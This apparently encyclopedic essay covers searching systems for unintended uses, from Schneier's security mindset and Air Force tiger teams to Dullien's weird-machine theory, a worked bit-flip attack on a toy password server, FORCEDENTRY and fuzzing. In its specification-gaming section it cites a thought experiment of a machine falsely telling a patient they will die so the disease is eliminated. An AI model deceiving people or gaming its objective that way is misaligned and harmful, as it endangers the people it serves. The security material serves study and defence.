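# Searching for unintended uses of systems as a safety research method

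## What it means to search for unintended uses

Searching for unintended uses means studying a system by finding out what people can make it do beyond what its designers intended. Attackers do this for gain, while security researchers do it to understand a flaw and, if possible, repair it before it causes harm. The simplest examples don't involve computers, but the approach developed in computer security, and AI safety researchers have since applied it to image classifiers, game-playing programs, chatbots and AI agents.

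*The Security Mindset* (2008), an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier that first ran in *Wired* as *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, gives two well-known examples of unintended uses. The first involves a toy company that sold ant farms without ants. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the company posted the ants. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested in the fact that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote down. The second example is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier noted that he could paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police to claim them as his own.

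The intended use of a system is what its designers meant it to do, whether or not they wrote it down. A specification is an explicit statement of which behaviour of a system is correct. For example, a company that sends ants by post means to supply its own customers. Its specification, if it had one, might be to post a tube of ants to the address on the order card. If a prankster writes someone else's address on the card, sending the ants there satisfies the specification but isn't the intended use. A bug, in the usual sense, is behaviour that departs from the specification, such as a clerk misreading the house number. The prank involves no bug because the company does what the specification requires.

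Schneier's essay also describes a case with higher stakes. A student in a security course at the University of Washington collected her car from a dealership's service desk by giving only her surname, and wondered who else could do the same. A security property is a condition that has to hold even when somebody is trying to break it. Here, the property is that only the owner or the owner's delegate drives the car away. Accepting a surname as proof of identity is a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone bring a system into a state its designers did not intend and that can matter for security. An exploit is a sequence of inputs that uses a vulnerability to break a security property. In this case it would be a single input, the owner's surname given by someone the owner had not sent.

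Whether the flaw matters depends on the threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Here, the attacker is a thief who knows a customer's name and can walk up to the desk. The same thief would fail at a small garage where the staff know every customer by sight. The student did not quite have a proof of concept, a working demonstration that a claimed flaw is real, because the car was hers. She would have had one if a friend had collected the car with her permission and the dealership's. Whether the dealership should change its procedure depends on liability and insurance, which Schneier treats as separate from noticing the weakness.

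### What a search can find

The car is an example of a broken security property. The ants are an example of a capability nobody planned, because the company had built a service for delivering live insects to strangers. Serious harms from this are hard to name, so one might reasonably ask why it matters.

In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ed Felten argues that an adversary can often combine several harmless anomalies into a dangerous one. Companies that wanted no replies to their emails used to give a made-up sender address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control. Presumably they assumed any stray replies would be lost and therefore harmless. Then a man registered the domain and began to receive the replies, including automatic bounces of misaddressed messages. Some of these bounces contained copies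 of the original emails, with bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Felten advises removing such oddities even when no danger comes to mind, because someone cleverer may think of one.

A search can also find ways to score well on the stated measure of a task without doing what the task was for, which researchers call specification gaming. For example, if a call centre rates its staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour, an employee can get the top score by hanging up on people. The employee hasn't broken into anything and the count is accurate, but it was only a stand-in for helping callers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, gives another example in a thought experiment in *AI Risk and the Security Mindset*. A patient asks a machine for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine falsely tells the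 patient that they are certain to die, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost.

These findings need different kinds of evidence. To show that a security property fails, a researcher must first state the property and whom it should hold against. To show an unplanned capability, the researcher only needs to demonstrate it. To show specification gaming, the researcher must appeal to a purpose that the measure left out, and people can disagree about what that purpose was.

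### Ordinary testing and the search for misuse

Searching for unintended uses of a system means looking for any input that leads to an unacceptable outcome, including inputs no sensible user would try. If f(x) is the system's response to an input x, and B is the set of unacceptable outcomes, the searcher looks for at least one x for which f(x) falls in B. The search succeeds however rarely anyone would stumble on that input. This differs from the functional testing engineers already do, in which the tester picks a finite list of inputs that users will plausibly supply and checks each output against the specification.

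The two habits of mind differ in whether they discount rare failures. Several readers of Schneier's essay objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, replied that engineers usually examine failures with no intelligence behind them, such as a flood, a lightning strike, or a load above the limit. A commenter on Felten's post gives the example of programs that pack several documents into one file and mark the edges of each with a random string, without checking whether that string already occurs in the document. It almost never will by chance. But if the program builds the string from the time of day and a counter, a person who knows both can write a document that contains it.

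In *Security Testing Terminology and Concepts*, the standards body ETSI describes robustness testing as building thousands of misuse cases for each use case. Many test cases are not enough, though, because nobody has a specification of the flaws. Clark Weissman, who devised the best-known early method of searching, makes this point in a guideline for the US Navy's *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems* (1995). For systems with high security ratings, he defines a flaw as an unspecified capability that someone can exploit. Testers therefore have to imagine specifications for undocumented behaviour and base their tests on them.

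### Ignoring the labels

Even a system built by competent people can have unintended capabilities. In *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, the essayist Gwern Branwen explains this by the gap between a system's labels and its actual parts. Designers and users think of a video game as having walls and levels, and of a building as having doors and locks, but the underlying parts follow their own rules, which do not include these concepts. Gwern describes the hacker mindset as reductionism taken to an extreme. The hacker "unsees" the familiar objects, works out how the parts behave, and uses the parts to change the system at will.

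Speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, routinely search for unintended uses of a game. A wall that seems solid to an ordinary player is stored in the machine's memory as a set of numbers, as are the character's position and speed. A speedrunner can deliberately overload the memory to cause errors that give the character unlimited velocity or shift it into a different set of coordinates, and so reach the end by a route the level designers didn't plan.

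People label the door as the way into a room, so owners put heavy locks on a solid door beside a thin partition. Gwern cites the hotel burglar Bill Mason, who found the door to a manager's office too closely watched. Mason broke into the suite next to the office and cut through the back of a closet with a drywall knife. At Los Alamos, the physicist Richard Feynman got at classified papers by reaching in underneath the drawers.

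The lock itself can also work differently from how people imagine. Matt Blaze showed in 2003 that a master-keyed lock checks each position along the key separately, so it accepts any mixture of the master key and the ordinary one. Most of us imagine that it accepts only those two keys. Someone can therefore work out the master key one position at a time, like a password that can be guessed letter by letter. For a lock with five positions and ten possible depths (round numbers, for illustration), the worst case falls from 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations to 5 × 10 = 50.

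Gwern also claims that such backdoors must exist unless someone has carefully engineered them away, because "permission", explained in terms of bits, is eventually just a circuit going one way or the other. I think this is right about the parts, which allow more than their labels suggest, but it leaves open whether an outsider can reach any given forbidden state with the inputs available. Computer scientists explain more exactly how the extra capability arises, using the concept of a weird machine, the unintended computer that appears when a program's normal operations act on states its designers never meant to exist.

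Expertise can make unintended uses harder to find, because an expert has learned more about what each part of a system is for and has to set more of that knowledge aside. Evolutionary algorithms, automated solvers and animals never learned the intended uses. They do very badly at first without that guidance, but given enough time they surprise the experts by trying things that anyone who knew the intended uses would have ruled out.

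### Penetration teams and the flaw hypothesis method

People have searched for unintended uses in an organised way since the introduction of time-sharing, which lets many users work on one computer at once. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the US military's distinctive concern with computer security to the arrival of time-sharing in the 1960s. Once people with different clearances shared a machine, software had to keep them apart. In the 1970s the US Air Force sent "tiger teams" to test whether it did. Today this would count as red teaming, an authorised attempt to make a system fail in order to learn from the failure.

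Roger Schell, an Air Force officer who took part, described the results in *Computer Security* (1979). The team worked as a legitimate user with limited access and tried to reach information beyond it. It found serious weaknesses within hours or days in every evaluation Schell joined. On one IBM machine, the team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. The designers had protected the passwords but overlooked that the command for printing files could print them. Schell was arguing for a research programme that the Air Force had just cancelled, and he reports only cases he saw himself, so his article is not a survey. But the cases are specific, and some have other witnesses. A developer of Multics, an operating system with an unusually good reputation for security, recalls on the history site Multicians that the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper.

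Karger and Schell recount in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that the Air Force had proposed a project to improve the security of Multics, but its maker, Honeywell, declined because it considered the system secure enough already. The Multics study team broke into the system to show that it was not. One flaw let a user alter a request after Multics had checked that it was permissible but before Multics carried it out. Honeywell corrected the flaws the team reported, but the corrections introduced a new flaw, which the team used to break in again.

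Weissman's approach, the flaw hypothesis method, gave this work an order. It has four stages:

1. The team studies the system and lists flaws it might have, drawing on past break-ins, unclear points in the design and gaps between components.
2. It confirms or rejects each suspicion, mostly on paper, with live tests where paper is not enough.
3. It generalises, treating each confirmed flaw as a possible instance of a wider weakness.
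4. It recommends a repair, or outside precautions such as guards and higher clearances where repair is impractical.

The opening stage always produces too long a list of possible flaws, so the team has to rank them. According to ATIS's glossary entry *flaw hypothesis methodology*, the ranking depends on how probable each flaw is, how easily someone could exploit it, and how much control it would yield.

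A graduate class at the University of Michigan tried the method on the university's own time-sharing system, with the computing centre's full cooperation. Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues report in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* that the twelve students had no formal experience of penetration work and doubted that they would find anything the regular staff had missed. The students suspected a weakness in how certain system routines checked the memory addresses that a user's program gave them. The list of addresses lay in memory that the user controlled, so it could change after the routine checked it and before the routine used it. They confirmed the weakness with a small test program, then generalised from it and found essentially the same flaw in several other routines. The flaw was enough to give a user complete control of the machine.

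This is the same flaw as the one in Multics, in a different system from a different maker. The US National Bureau of Standards (1976) had complained that the same flaw kept turning up in different systems. That recurrence is the best argument for the generalising stage, because a team that reports one faulty routine gets only that routine repaired.

A fresh perspective seems to help most when it comes with knowledge of the system. Schell writes that junior and inexperienced professionals consistently managed to break in when assigned to, and that new teams tended to find holes after earlier teams had found all they could. This fits Gwern's view that familiarity with a system makes its flaws harder to see. But the Michigan students, who also succeeded, spent their first weeks learning the system's internals from the people who ran it, and Weissman wants teams to include people who know the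 target well, alongside "creative folks with bizarre ideas".

Practitioners disagreed somewhat about how far a team should go in demonstrating its findings. Weissman advises against spending much effort on working exploits, since the team could find more flaws in the same time, but the Multics team needed one to persuade Honeywell. A demonstration helps when a system's owner doubts the problem, while an owner who already accepts it gets more from a longer list of flaws. Teachers of the method have sided with Weissman. UC Davis' *Computer and Information Security* (2025) says that a penetration study is useful for its documentation and conclusions, whether or not the attempt succeeded. UC Davis' *Lecture 23* (2026) still teaches students to study the system, form and test hypotheses, and then generalise.

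### What testing cannot show

Weissman admits that a penetration test usually ends when the money or the people run out, which leaves the owner wondering what flaws the team missed. *Software Engineering Techniques* (1970), Buxton and Randell's report on a 1969 NATO conference in Rome, records a relevant exchange. Alan Perlis suggested that a number of properly studied test cases would exhaust the testing problem, and the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra replied that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

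Dijkstra used arithmetic to support his remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. In *On the reliability of programs*, he considers the multiplication instruction on his university's computer, which worked with 27-bit numbers. There are 2²⁷ × 2²⁷ = 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at 2¹⁴ per second, trying each one once would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or roughly 30,000 years. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), he argues that random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because the sample is a negligible fraction of the whole and will miss entire classes of critical cases. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception: a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying them all, though in practice the set must also be small.

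Dijkstra concluded that confidence in a program has to come from reasoning about its internal structure. Schell wanted the same for security. He wanted a small kernel that every access to information must pass through, with a mathematical proof that the kernel's design permits no unauthorised access whatever the other programs do. In *Security Mindset*, abramdemski observes that constructing such an argument is a different skill from finding holes. Weissman claims only that a search that finds no holes puts a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an attacker would need. Schell distrusted even that limited assurance. He thought the Air Force was lucky that its computers were so easy to break into, and expected the greater danger to come later, when tiger teams began failing to break in and people could plausibly cite those failures as proof of security.

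## The weird machine: a password server and one flipped bit

A failed search proves little, as Schell feared, but a successful search in software usually shows that the system contains a weird machine, which an attacker can program by choosing inputs. This idea explains why a tiny flaw can give an attacker so much power. It also led to a proof that, in one small program, a certain kind of flaw gives the attacker no advantage.

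### Where the term comes from

Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, first used the term "weird machine" in an invited talk in 2009, according to his page *What are Weird Machines?* He used it to describe what skilled attackers do when they find a second computer inside a program and control it through the inputs they send. He gave a shorter version of the talk, *Hackers and Computer Science*, in December 2010 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference. There he argued that hacking had become an engineering discipline with its own ideas, although most academics saw it as a loose collection of tricks.

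Thomas Dullien, a security researcher who also publishes as Halvar Flake, took up the term in *Exploitation and state machines* (2011). He described exploitation as "setting up, instantiating, and programming the weird machine". He claimed no credit for the ideas. He called them folklore and said somebody should write them down before people published twenty papers claiming to have invented them.

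*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces the practice behind the term. The early attacks it describes worked on programs that copied an input into a fixed space in memory without checking its length. The attacker put new instructions in the input, and the overflow made the program run them. In 1997 a hacker called Solar Designer showed that attackers could instead use instructions already in the program's own libraries. By 2000 others were chaining several of these borrowed pieces together, so that the input determined which parts of the target's code would run, in what order and on what data. Bratus and colleagues call the borrowed pieces "weird instructions" because an attacker uses them much as a programmer uses a processor's built-in instructions.

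A weird instruction can come from routine memory management. A memory allocator hands out blocks of memory and takes them back. One well-known allocator keeps its free blocks in a linked list, in which each block contains the addresses of its neighbours. When a program returns a block, the allocator updates those addresses. If an attacker has overwritten them, the same update lets the attacker write a chosen value to a chosen location. The allocator's code still runs as written, but it uses addresses that its author assumed nobody else could change.

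### An exploit as a proof

A proof by construction shows that something exists by producing an example. To prove that 8,633 is not a prime number, you only need to write 89 × 97. Bratus and colleagues argue that a working exploit is a proof of this kind. The owner of a system believes that no input can make it carry out a certain computation. The exploit is an input that does, so it refutes the belief, and anyone who doubts this can run the exploit. They describe an exploit as the counterpart of a correctness proof, which must cover every input, as the proof for the seL4 operating system kernel does.

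The beliefs that exploits refute may once have been true. Bratus and colleagues recall the Good Times hoax, a warning that anyone who read a certain email would suffer terrible damage. Experts laughed, because emails then contained only text and text could not take over a computer. A few years later, email programs began to run code in messages, and "don't open emails from strangers" became serious advice. People who had missed the change were still relying on an argument that was correct only for the older programs.

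Academic papers have often tried to show the power of an attack technique by proving that it is Turing-complete, meaning that it could carry out any computation given enough memory and time. In *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (2016), Dullien calls this a misuse of the term. A designer can deliberately build a Turing-complete machine that violates no security property. A web browser, for example, runs whatever program a page contains, as its users want. Dullien asks instead whether the attacker can break a security property. To state such a property, he first has to say what the designers wanted to build.

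### The machine the designer wanted

A finite-state machine is a list of states with rules that determine the next state and the output for each state and input. A turnstile is a simple example with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. Every real program runs on a computer with limited memory, so it is also a finite-state machine, though usually one with far too many states to draw.

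Dullien uses the term "intended finite-state machine" for the machine the designer wanted. It does exactly what the designer wants, so by definition it has no bugs. It is a mathematical description of the program's intended use, and usually nobody has written it down in full.

His full account is in a 2017 paper, *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, which works through one small example. A server keeps secrets for people and returns each secret to whoever presents the right password. Passwords and secrets are 32-bit numbers, and every input is a pair of them, (p, s). The server follows three rules:

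- If p is new, neither number is zero and the server holds fewer than 5,000 pairs, it stores the pair.
- If the server already holds a pair with password p, and s is not zero, it prints the stored secret and deletes the pair.
- In all other cases it prints 0 as an error message.

The server has no separate commands for depositing and withdrawing, so a wrong guess at a password becomes a new deposit. Its state is the set of pairs it currently holds. There are already about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible states with exactly one pair stored, but the three rules cover all of them.

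The security property is that nobody should get a secret more easily than by guessing. Dullien makes this precise with a game, as cryptographers do. The attacker picks a strategy and may use the server for a while. The defender then draws a password and a secret at random and deposits them. The attacker uses the server again, and wins if the defender's secret appears anywhere in the server's output. If the attacker makes n attempts in total, the property is

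P(the attacker obtains the secret) ≤ n / 2³².

A single attempt has a 1 in 2³² chance of success, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. A million attempts have a chance of about 1 in 4,300, and an attacker would need more than two billion for an even chance. Attempts made before the deposit also count, because any number the server prints might equal the secret.

### Sane, transitory and weird states

The designer has only a general-purpose computer, so they have to write a program that makes it behave like this intended machine. Dullien therefore treats all software as an emulator of the machine its designer intended.

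His toy computer has 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, and a handful of instructions for adding, copying, jumping, reading and printing. Its memory can be in 2 to the power 2,097,152 different states. The intended server has fewer than 2 to the power 320,000, which leaves room for a great many states that the designer never thought about. Dullien sorts the computer's states into three groups:

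- A sane state represents some state of the intended machine. Many sane states can represent the same one, because a single stored pair could sit in any of 5,000 places in memory.
- A transitory state occurs partway through an intended change, for example when the program has written down a new password but not yet its secret. From here the computer always reaches the sane state it was heading for, whatever inputs arrive, and it prints nothing on the way.
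- A weird state is any other state. Memory that contains two pairs with the same password is an example, because the intended server never holds two such pairs.

Programmers' mistakes are the most common cause of weird states, but damaged files and hardware faults can also cause them. Dullien's example of a hardware fault is Rowhammer, a bit-flipping defect in memory chips that attackers have learned to exploit.

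The program doesn't detect that it has reached a weird state, so it keeps applying the operations meant for sane states. These operations usually turn one weird state into another. Dullien defines the weird machine as the computing device that arises when the program's implementation of the intended machine's transitions operates on weird states. The weird machine stops when the computer returns to a sane or transitory state.

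We normally think of code as the program and input as the data it works on. An attacker can't change the code but can choose the input, so from the attacker's side the input is the program and the contents of memory are the data. Dullien points out that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. The difference doesn't matter in practice while the computer is in a sane state, because inputs lead only to other states the designer allowed. In a weird state, each input acts as an instruction whose effect nobody planned.

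Exploitation has three parts. During setup, the attacker steers the program into a suitable sane state. During instantiation, the program moves from that state into a weird state. During programming, the attacker sends inputs that make the weird machine violate a security property.

All of this depends on saying what the intended machine is, which is hard for ordinary software and harder for a neural network. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, by Jennifer Paykin and colleagues, objects that programmers struggle to apply the theory because they rarely think of their programs as state machines. Its alternative starts from compilation, the translation of a program into a form the computer can run. A translation is secure if it gives attackers no abilities they lacked in the original programming language. This suits programmers better because they know their language. Dullien's version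 has the advantage of also covering faults unrelated to translation, such as a bit that flips in a memory chip.

### The linked list

Dullien writes the server in two ways and lets the attacker flip a single bit of memory, once, at a time the attacker chooses. The bit can be anywhere except in the first seven cells, which stand for the processor's registers. Few real attackers can flip a bit this precisely, but Dullien chose a strong attacker because a program that withstands a strong attacker also withstands weaker ones.

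One version of the server stores its password-secret pairs in a flat array, a row of 5,000 slots with two cells each. To find a password, the program checks every slot in turn from the beginning. The other version uses linked lists to save time. Each record has three cells, for the password, the secret and the address of the next record. One list connects the records in use and another connects the free ones.

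One flipped bit is enough to break the linked-list version. If we number the cells from 0, as Dullien's diagrams do, the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker deposits three pairs, which fill cells 0 to 8. The defender's deposit goes into the next record, with the password in cell 9 and the secret in cell 10.
2. The attacker withdraws two of the three pairs and deposits two new ones. The record that starts at cell 3 now contains the address of the record that starts at cell 6. So far, every input has been legitimate and the memory is in a sane state.
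3. The attacker flips the last bit of that address, which changes it from 6 (binary 110) to 7 (binary 111). The chain now leads into the middle of a record. The program will read cell 7, which holds the attacker's own secret, as a password. It will read cell 8 as the matching secret, and cell 9, the defender's password, as the address of the next record.
4. The attacker sends the number in cell 7 as a password. The program finds a match, prints the useless contents of cell 8 and releases the supposed record. To release a record, it writes the address of the next free one into the third cell. That address is 12, so the program overwrites the defender's password with 12.
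5. The attacker sends 12 as a password, and the server prints the defender's secret.

In Dullien's terms, the first seven inputs are the setup, the flipped bit is the instantiation and the last two inputs are a two-line program for the weird machine. According to the security property, nine attempts should succeed about once in 477 million games, but this attack succeeds essentially every time. The damaging instruction in step 4 was part of the ordinary routine for releasing a record.

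### The flat array

No cell in the flat array contains the address of another cell, so a flipped bit changes one password or one secret and doesn't affect how the program reads the rest of memory. The possible cases are therefore few enough to list. The 2017 paper covers flips in stored pairs, and the 2016 talk adds flips in empty slots.

| What the flip changes | Resulting state | What the attacker gets |
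|---|---|---|
| A stored password, to an unused number | Sane | A pair with a different password, which is no easier to guess |
| A stored secret, to another nonzero number | Sane | A pair with a different secret |
| A stored password, to 0 | Sane | An empty slot, as after a withdrawal |
| A stored password, to one already in use | Weird | Whichever of the two secrets comes first in memory |
| A stored secret, to 0 | Weird | A printed 0 |
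| The password cell of an empty slot | Weird | A printed 0 |
| The secret cell of an empty slot | Weird | Nothing, because the next deposit overwrites it |

None of these looks useful, but an attacker might combine one of them with a clever series of inputs. Dullien rules this out by showing that for any attacker who can flip a bit, he can construct another who can't, but who gets at least the same outputs by sending some extra inputs. So if the attacker without the flip can't break the security property, neither can the one with it. The proof assumes that the flat-array server is secure when nobody tampers with its memory.

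Suppose the flip changes one bit of a password that the attacker knows. The imitator can withdraw that secret and deposit it again under the changed password. The only difficulty is getting it back into the same slot, because the program puts each deposit into the first empty one. The imitator may have to fill up to 4,999 earlier slots with dummy pairs and withdraw them afterwards. That takes at most 2 × 4,999 = 9,998 extra inputs, which Dullien rounds up to 10,000. If the attacker doesn't know the password, flipping one of its bits only replaces one unknown number with another.

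Two pairs with the same password are harder to imitate, because an ordinary attacker can't create them. The imitator instead stores one of the pairs under a spare password, a number that neither side ever sends, and withdraws whichever pair the program would have found first. A spare password exists unless the two sides use every possible password, which would take about 2³² steps, and by then plain guessing would have worked just as well.

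The proof's conclusion needs a small correction, at least in the preprint. If the attacker with the flip makes n attempts, the imitator makes at most n + 10,000 and succeeds at least as often. The security property applies to the imitator, so both succeed with probability at most (n + 10,000) / 2³². Dullien wants the stronger result that the flip is worth less than one bit of the secret. He supposes that the attacker with the flip succeeds with probability greater than n / 2³¹, twice what the property allows, and derives a contradiction. But the supposition contradicts the imitator's limit only if 2n is at least n + 10,000, which means the attacker makes at least 10,000 attempts.

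For shorter attacks, the argument proves a weaker bound. With nine attempts, it limits the attacker's chance of winning to 10,009 / 2³², or about 1 in 429,000, while the original property allows 1 in 477 million. The gap probably comes from how the argument counts inputs, because the extra inputs move dummy pairs around rather than guess passwords. Even the weaker bound keeps the attacker's chance far below that for the linked list, where nine inputs were enough to win every time.

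The program listing in the paper also shows how closely such a proof depends on the property it starts from. When the flat-array program releases a pair, it sets the password cell to zero but leaves the secret in memory until another deposit overwrites it. After the owner has retrieved a secret, an attacker can flip one bit in the empty password cell, which gives the old secret a new password that the attacker knows. This can't happen in Dullien's game, because the defender makes one deposit and never retrieves it. The version in his talk sets both cells to zero, which removes the problem.

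Dullien distinguishes provable correctness from non-exploitability, a distinction that also applies to the mathematical proofs Schell wanted. A program is provably correct if no input can bring it into a weird state. It is non-exploitable by a given attacker if every weird state that attacker can reach leads back to a harmless sane one. A programmer could prove a linked-list server correct, and a faulty memory chip could still let an attacker obtain the secret. A program with a known bug might be non-exploitable if the bug leads only to states like those in the table.

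### Consequences for attackers and defenders

Complexity tends to help the attacker, since the weird machine's instructions are the program's own operations. The linked list made the server faster but also gave the attacker a way to overwrite the defender's password. Dullien thinks very little complexity is needed, and that a program which survives corrupted memory is the exception. He suspects that a linked list in the same memory as the flipped bit may already let an attacker do almost anything. Two versions of one toy server can't establish a general rule, so for that he relies on the experience of people who write exploits.

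Experts have often wrongly declared a flaw harmless. Dullien cites a bug in the mail server Sendmail, one in the web server Apache that involved copying a block of memory with a negative length, and the random bit flips caused by failing hardware. In each case, much of the profession believed that attackers could do nothing useful with the flaw, until somebody did. He compares judging a flaw to judging what programs someone could write for a computer that nobody has programmed, in a language that nobody designed. One working exploit proves that a flaw is exploitable, but to prove it harmless, somebody has to consider every weird state it can lead to and every series of inputs that might follow. That took seven cases for the flat array, but a web browser has too many for anyone to list.

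Dullien noted in 2011 that a program can crash hours after the mistake that caused it, so the place where it crashed may reveal little about what an attacker could have done in the meantime. He called a tool that rated crashes by their danger "essentially a biased coinflip". This supports Felten's advice to remove even oddities that look harmless.

The theory also predicts that many mitigations, which are defences that make a flaw harder to use without removing it, will disappoint. Dullien describes a cycle in which attackers use one route through the weird machine, defenders block it, and the attackers change it slightly. Months or years later somebody makes the new route public, and the cycle repeats. He compares blocking a single technique to banning a single idiom from a programming language, since programmers would soon find another way to express the same thing. The attacker has to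 do some extra work, but perhaps only once, because they can reuse the new technique in later attacks on the same program.

*How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, makes the same point with a historical case. Microsoft advertised Windows XP Service Pack 2 as a protection against overflow attacks because it stopped the computer from running instructions in the part of memory that attackers usually overflowed. But attackers could build whole programs from code the target already contained, without adding any instructions. The commentary describes the programmer's original error as only one of many ways to reach the same machine. Weird machines also exist below the level of software. *Computing with Time* builds them from side effects inside the processor, where ordinary analysis tools can't observe the computation. According to the commentary,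 the only obvious way to remove these side effects is to give up the complexity that makes modern processors fast.

Correcting a flaw is still useful, because it closes one way into a weird state and an attacker then has to find another. The argument applies mainly to defences that leave the way in open and block only one of the things an attacker might do afterwards. Dullien prefers mitigations that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program at once, such as the stack cookie, a value that a program places in memory and checks before continuing. If an overflow has changed the value, the program stops. He is more doubtful about control-flow integrity, a popular defence that prevents a program from executing its instructions in an order its author never allowed. Both versions of the password server have perfect control-flow integrity, but an attacker can still get the secret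 from the linked-list version.

### Restricting what inputs can express

If an attacker can use inputs as programs, one response is to limit what inputs can express. This is the idea of language-theoretic security, or LangSec, which Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson developed with Bratus and others. Every program that accepts input has to separate valid inputs from invalid ones. In mathematical terms, the valid inputs form a language, and the part of the program that checks them is a recogniser for that language.

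Some languages are much easier to recognise than others. A date written as eight digits needs only a very simple recogniser, which a programmer can test thoroughly or prove correct. Nested brackets need a slightly more powerful one, because it has to keep track of how many are open. Some formats even allow an input to contain an arbitrary program. No general method can determine in advance what such a program will do, or even whether it will stop, so no recogniser can reliably separate the safe inputs from the dangerous ones.

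LangSec researchers therefore recommend keeping input formats simple and checking the whole input before acting on any part of it. Many programs instead check part of the input, act on it, and then check more, so an input that turns out to be invalid may already have changed the program's state.

Simple formats also help when two programs must read the same message the same way. In 2013, researchers found that an Android app package could contain two files with the same name. The part of Android that checked the package's signature read one copy and the part that installed the app used the other, so an attacker could add unsigned code to a signed app. Bratus and colleagues point out that a designer can prove that two such readers always agree if the language is simple, but that beyond a certain level of complexity no algorithm can decide the question. They conclude that engineers should rethink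 Postel's principle, the old internet maxim that a program should be liberal in what it accepts.

Restricting a format also limits its legitimate users. People like documents that contain scripts, forms and animations, and companies have good commercial reasons to provide them. Simple inputs also don't protect against every kind of weird state. The inputs to Dullien's server are pairs of numbers, about the simplest language a designer could choose, and checking them more carefully would not have protected the linked-list version. LangSec aims to prevent weird states caused by badly checked input, while Dullien's analysis covers what an attacker can do once a program is in a weird state, however it got there.

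### FORCEDENTRY

In 2021, the research group Citizen Lab captured an exploit used against a Saudi activist's iPhone. It came from NSO Group, a company that sells hacking tools to governments, and it worked without the victim touching anything. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security team Project Zero, found that it contained an almost literal weird machine. When Apple's messaging app tried to make animated images loop, it would also open files in many other formats, including an old one for compressing black-and-white scans. That format stores small corrections to the shapes of letters, which the decoder applies with logical operations such as AND and XOR. The decoder goes through the file only once and can't run scripts, but a flaw allowed these operations to reach memory outside the image, and logical operations are enough to build a computer. The exploit used more than 70,000 drawing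 commands to assemble a small one, with registers and a 64-bit adder, and ran the next stage of the attack on it. Apple fixed the flaw in September 2021, and later reduced the number of formats that a message could reach and moved the decoding of animated images into a more isolated part of the system. A later NSO exploit also used an obscure image format, and Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes an initial guess that it would contain another computer built from image features, and reports that this guess was completely wrong.

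## Searching software for flaws, from random input to language models

Before attackers can program a weird machine, they need an input that puts the target into a weird state. One of the easiest ways to find such an input is fuzzing, automated testing that feeds a program large numbers of random or mutated inputs and checks for failures. According to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), a thesis on the technique, programmers already knew in the 1950s, when they still used punch cards, that random input exposed mistakes. Language models now search the same kinds of software by reading the code and running experiments on it. In 2026 they found flaws much faster than people could repair them.

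### Random characters and Unix

The term "fuzz" comes from a study of Unix, the operating system on which Linux and macOS are modelled. Miller, Fredriksen and So recall in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990) that one of them was working from home over a telephone line on a stormy night when the rain put stray characters on the line. Such noise was normal, but they were surprised that it could crash ordinary programs.

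Barton Miller turned the accident into a project for his graduate operating systems class in the autumn of 1988, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison still hosts the assignment. The team generated streams of random characters and fed them to 88 utilities, the small standard programs that come with Unix. They didn't need to know what any utility was for, because they counted a program as failing only if it crashed or hung, meaning that it kept running without ever finishing.

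Random characters crashed between 25% and 33% of the utilities on every version of Unix tested. An earlier report, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989), gives almost the same range, 24% to 33%, for six versions. One of the six had already gone through commercial product testing, so professional testers had missed mistakes that random characters could expose.

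The team's successors repeated the test for decades. In *Fuzz Revisited* (1995), Miller, Koski and colleagues found that every system they could compare with its 1990 results had become noticeably more reliable but still failed at a significant rate. The free utilities from GNU and Linux did better than the commercial ones. When the team simulated a computer that had run out of memory, they could crash almost half of the programs they tested. In a 2006 study of Apple's Mac OS, random input crashed only 7% of the command-line utilities, but it crashed 20 of 30 programs with graphical interfaces and caused two more to hang.

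In *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018), the security firm Trail of Bits describes using the original tools to look for bugs in then-current versions of Ubuntu Linux. Miller repeated his own tests in 2020 and found that purely random input still crashed standard utilities on Linux, FreeBSD and macOS.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program that expects a particular format. A program for viewing images will reject almost any random string at once, so most of its code never runs. Coverage-guided fuzzing solves part of this problem by recording which code each input reaches. It works as a loop:

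1. The fuzzer picks an input from a collection, which might start with a few small, valid image files.
2. It mutates the input, for example by flipping some bits or deleting a piece.
3. It runs the program on the result and records which parts of the code ran.
4. If the input reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the input for somebody to examine. It then starts again with another input.

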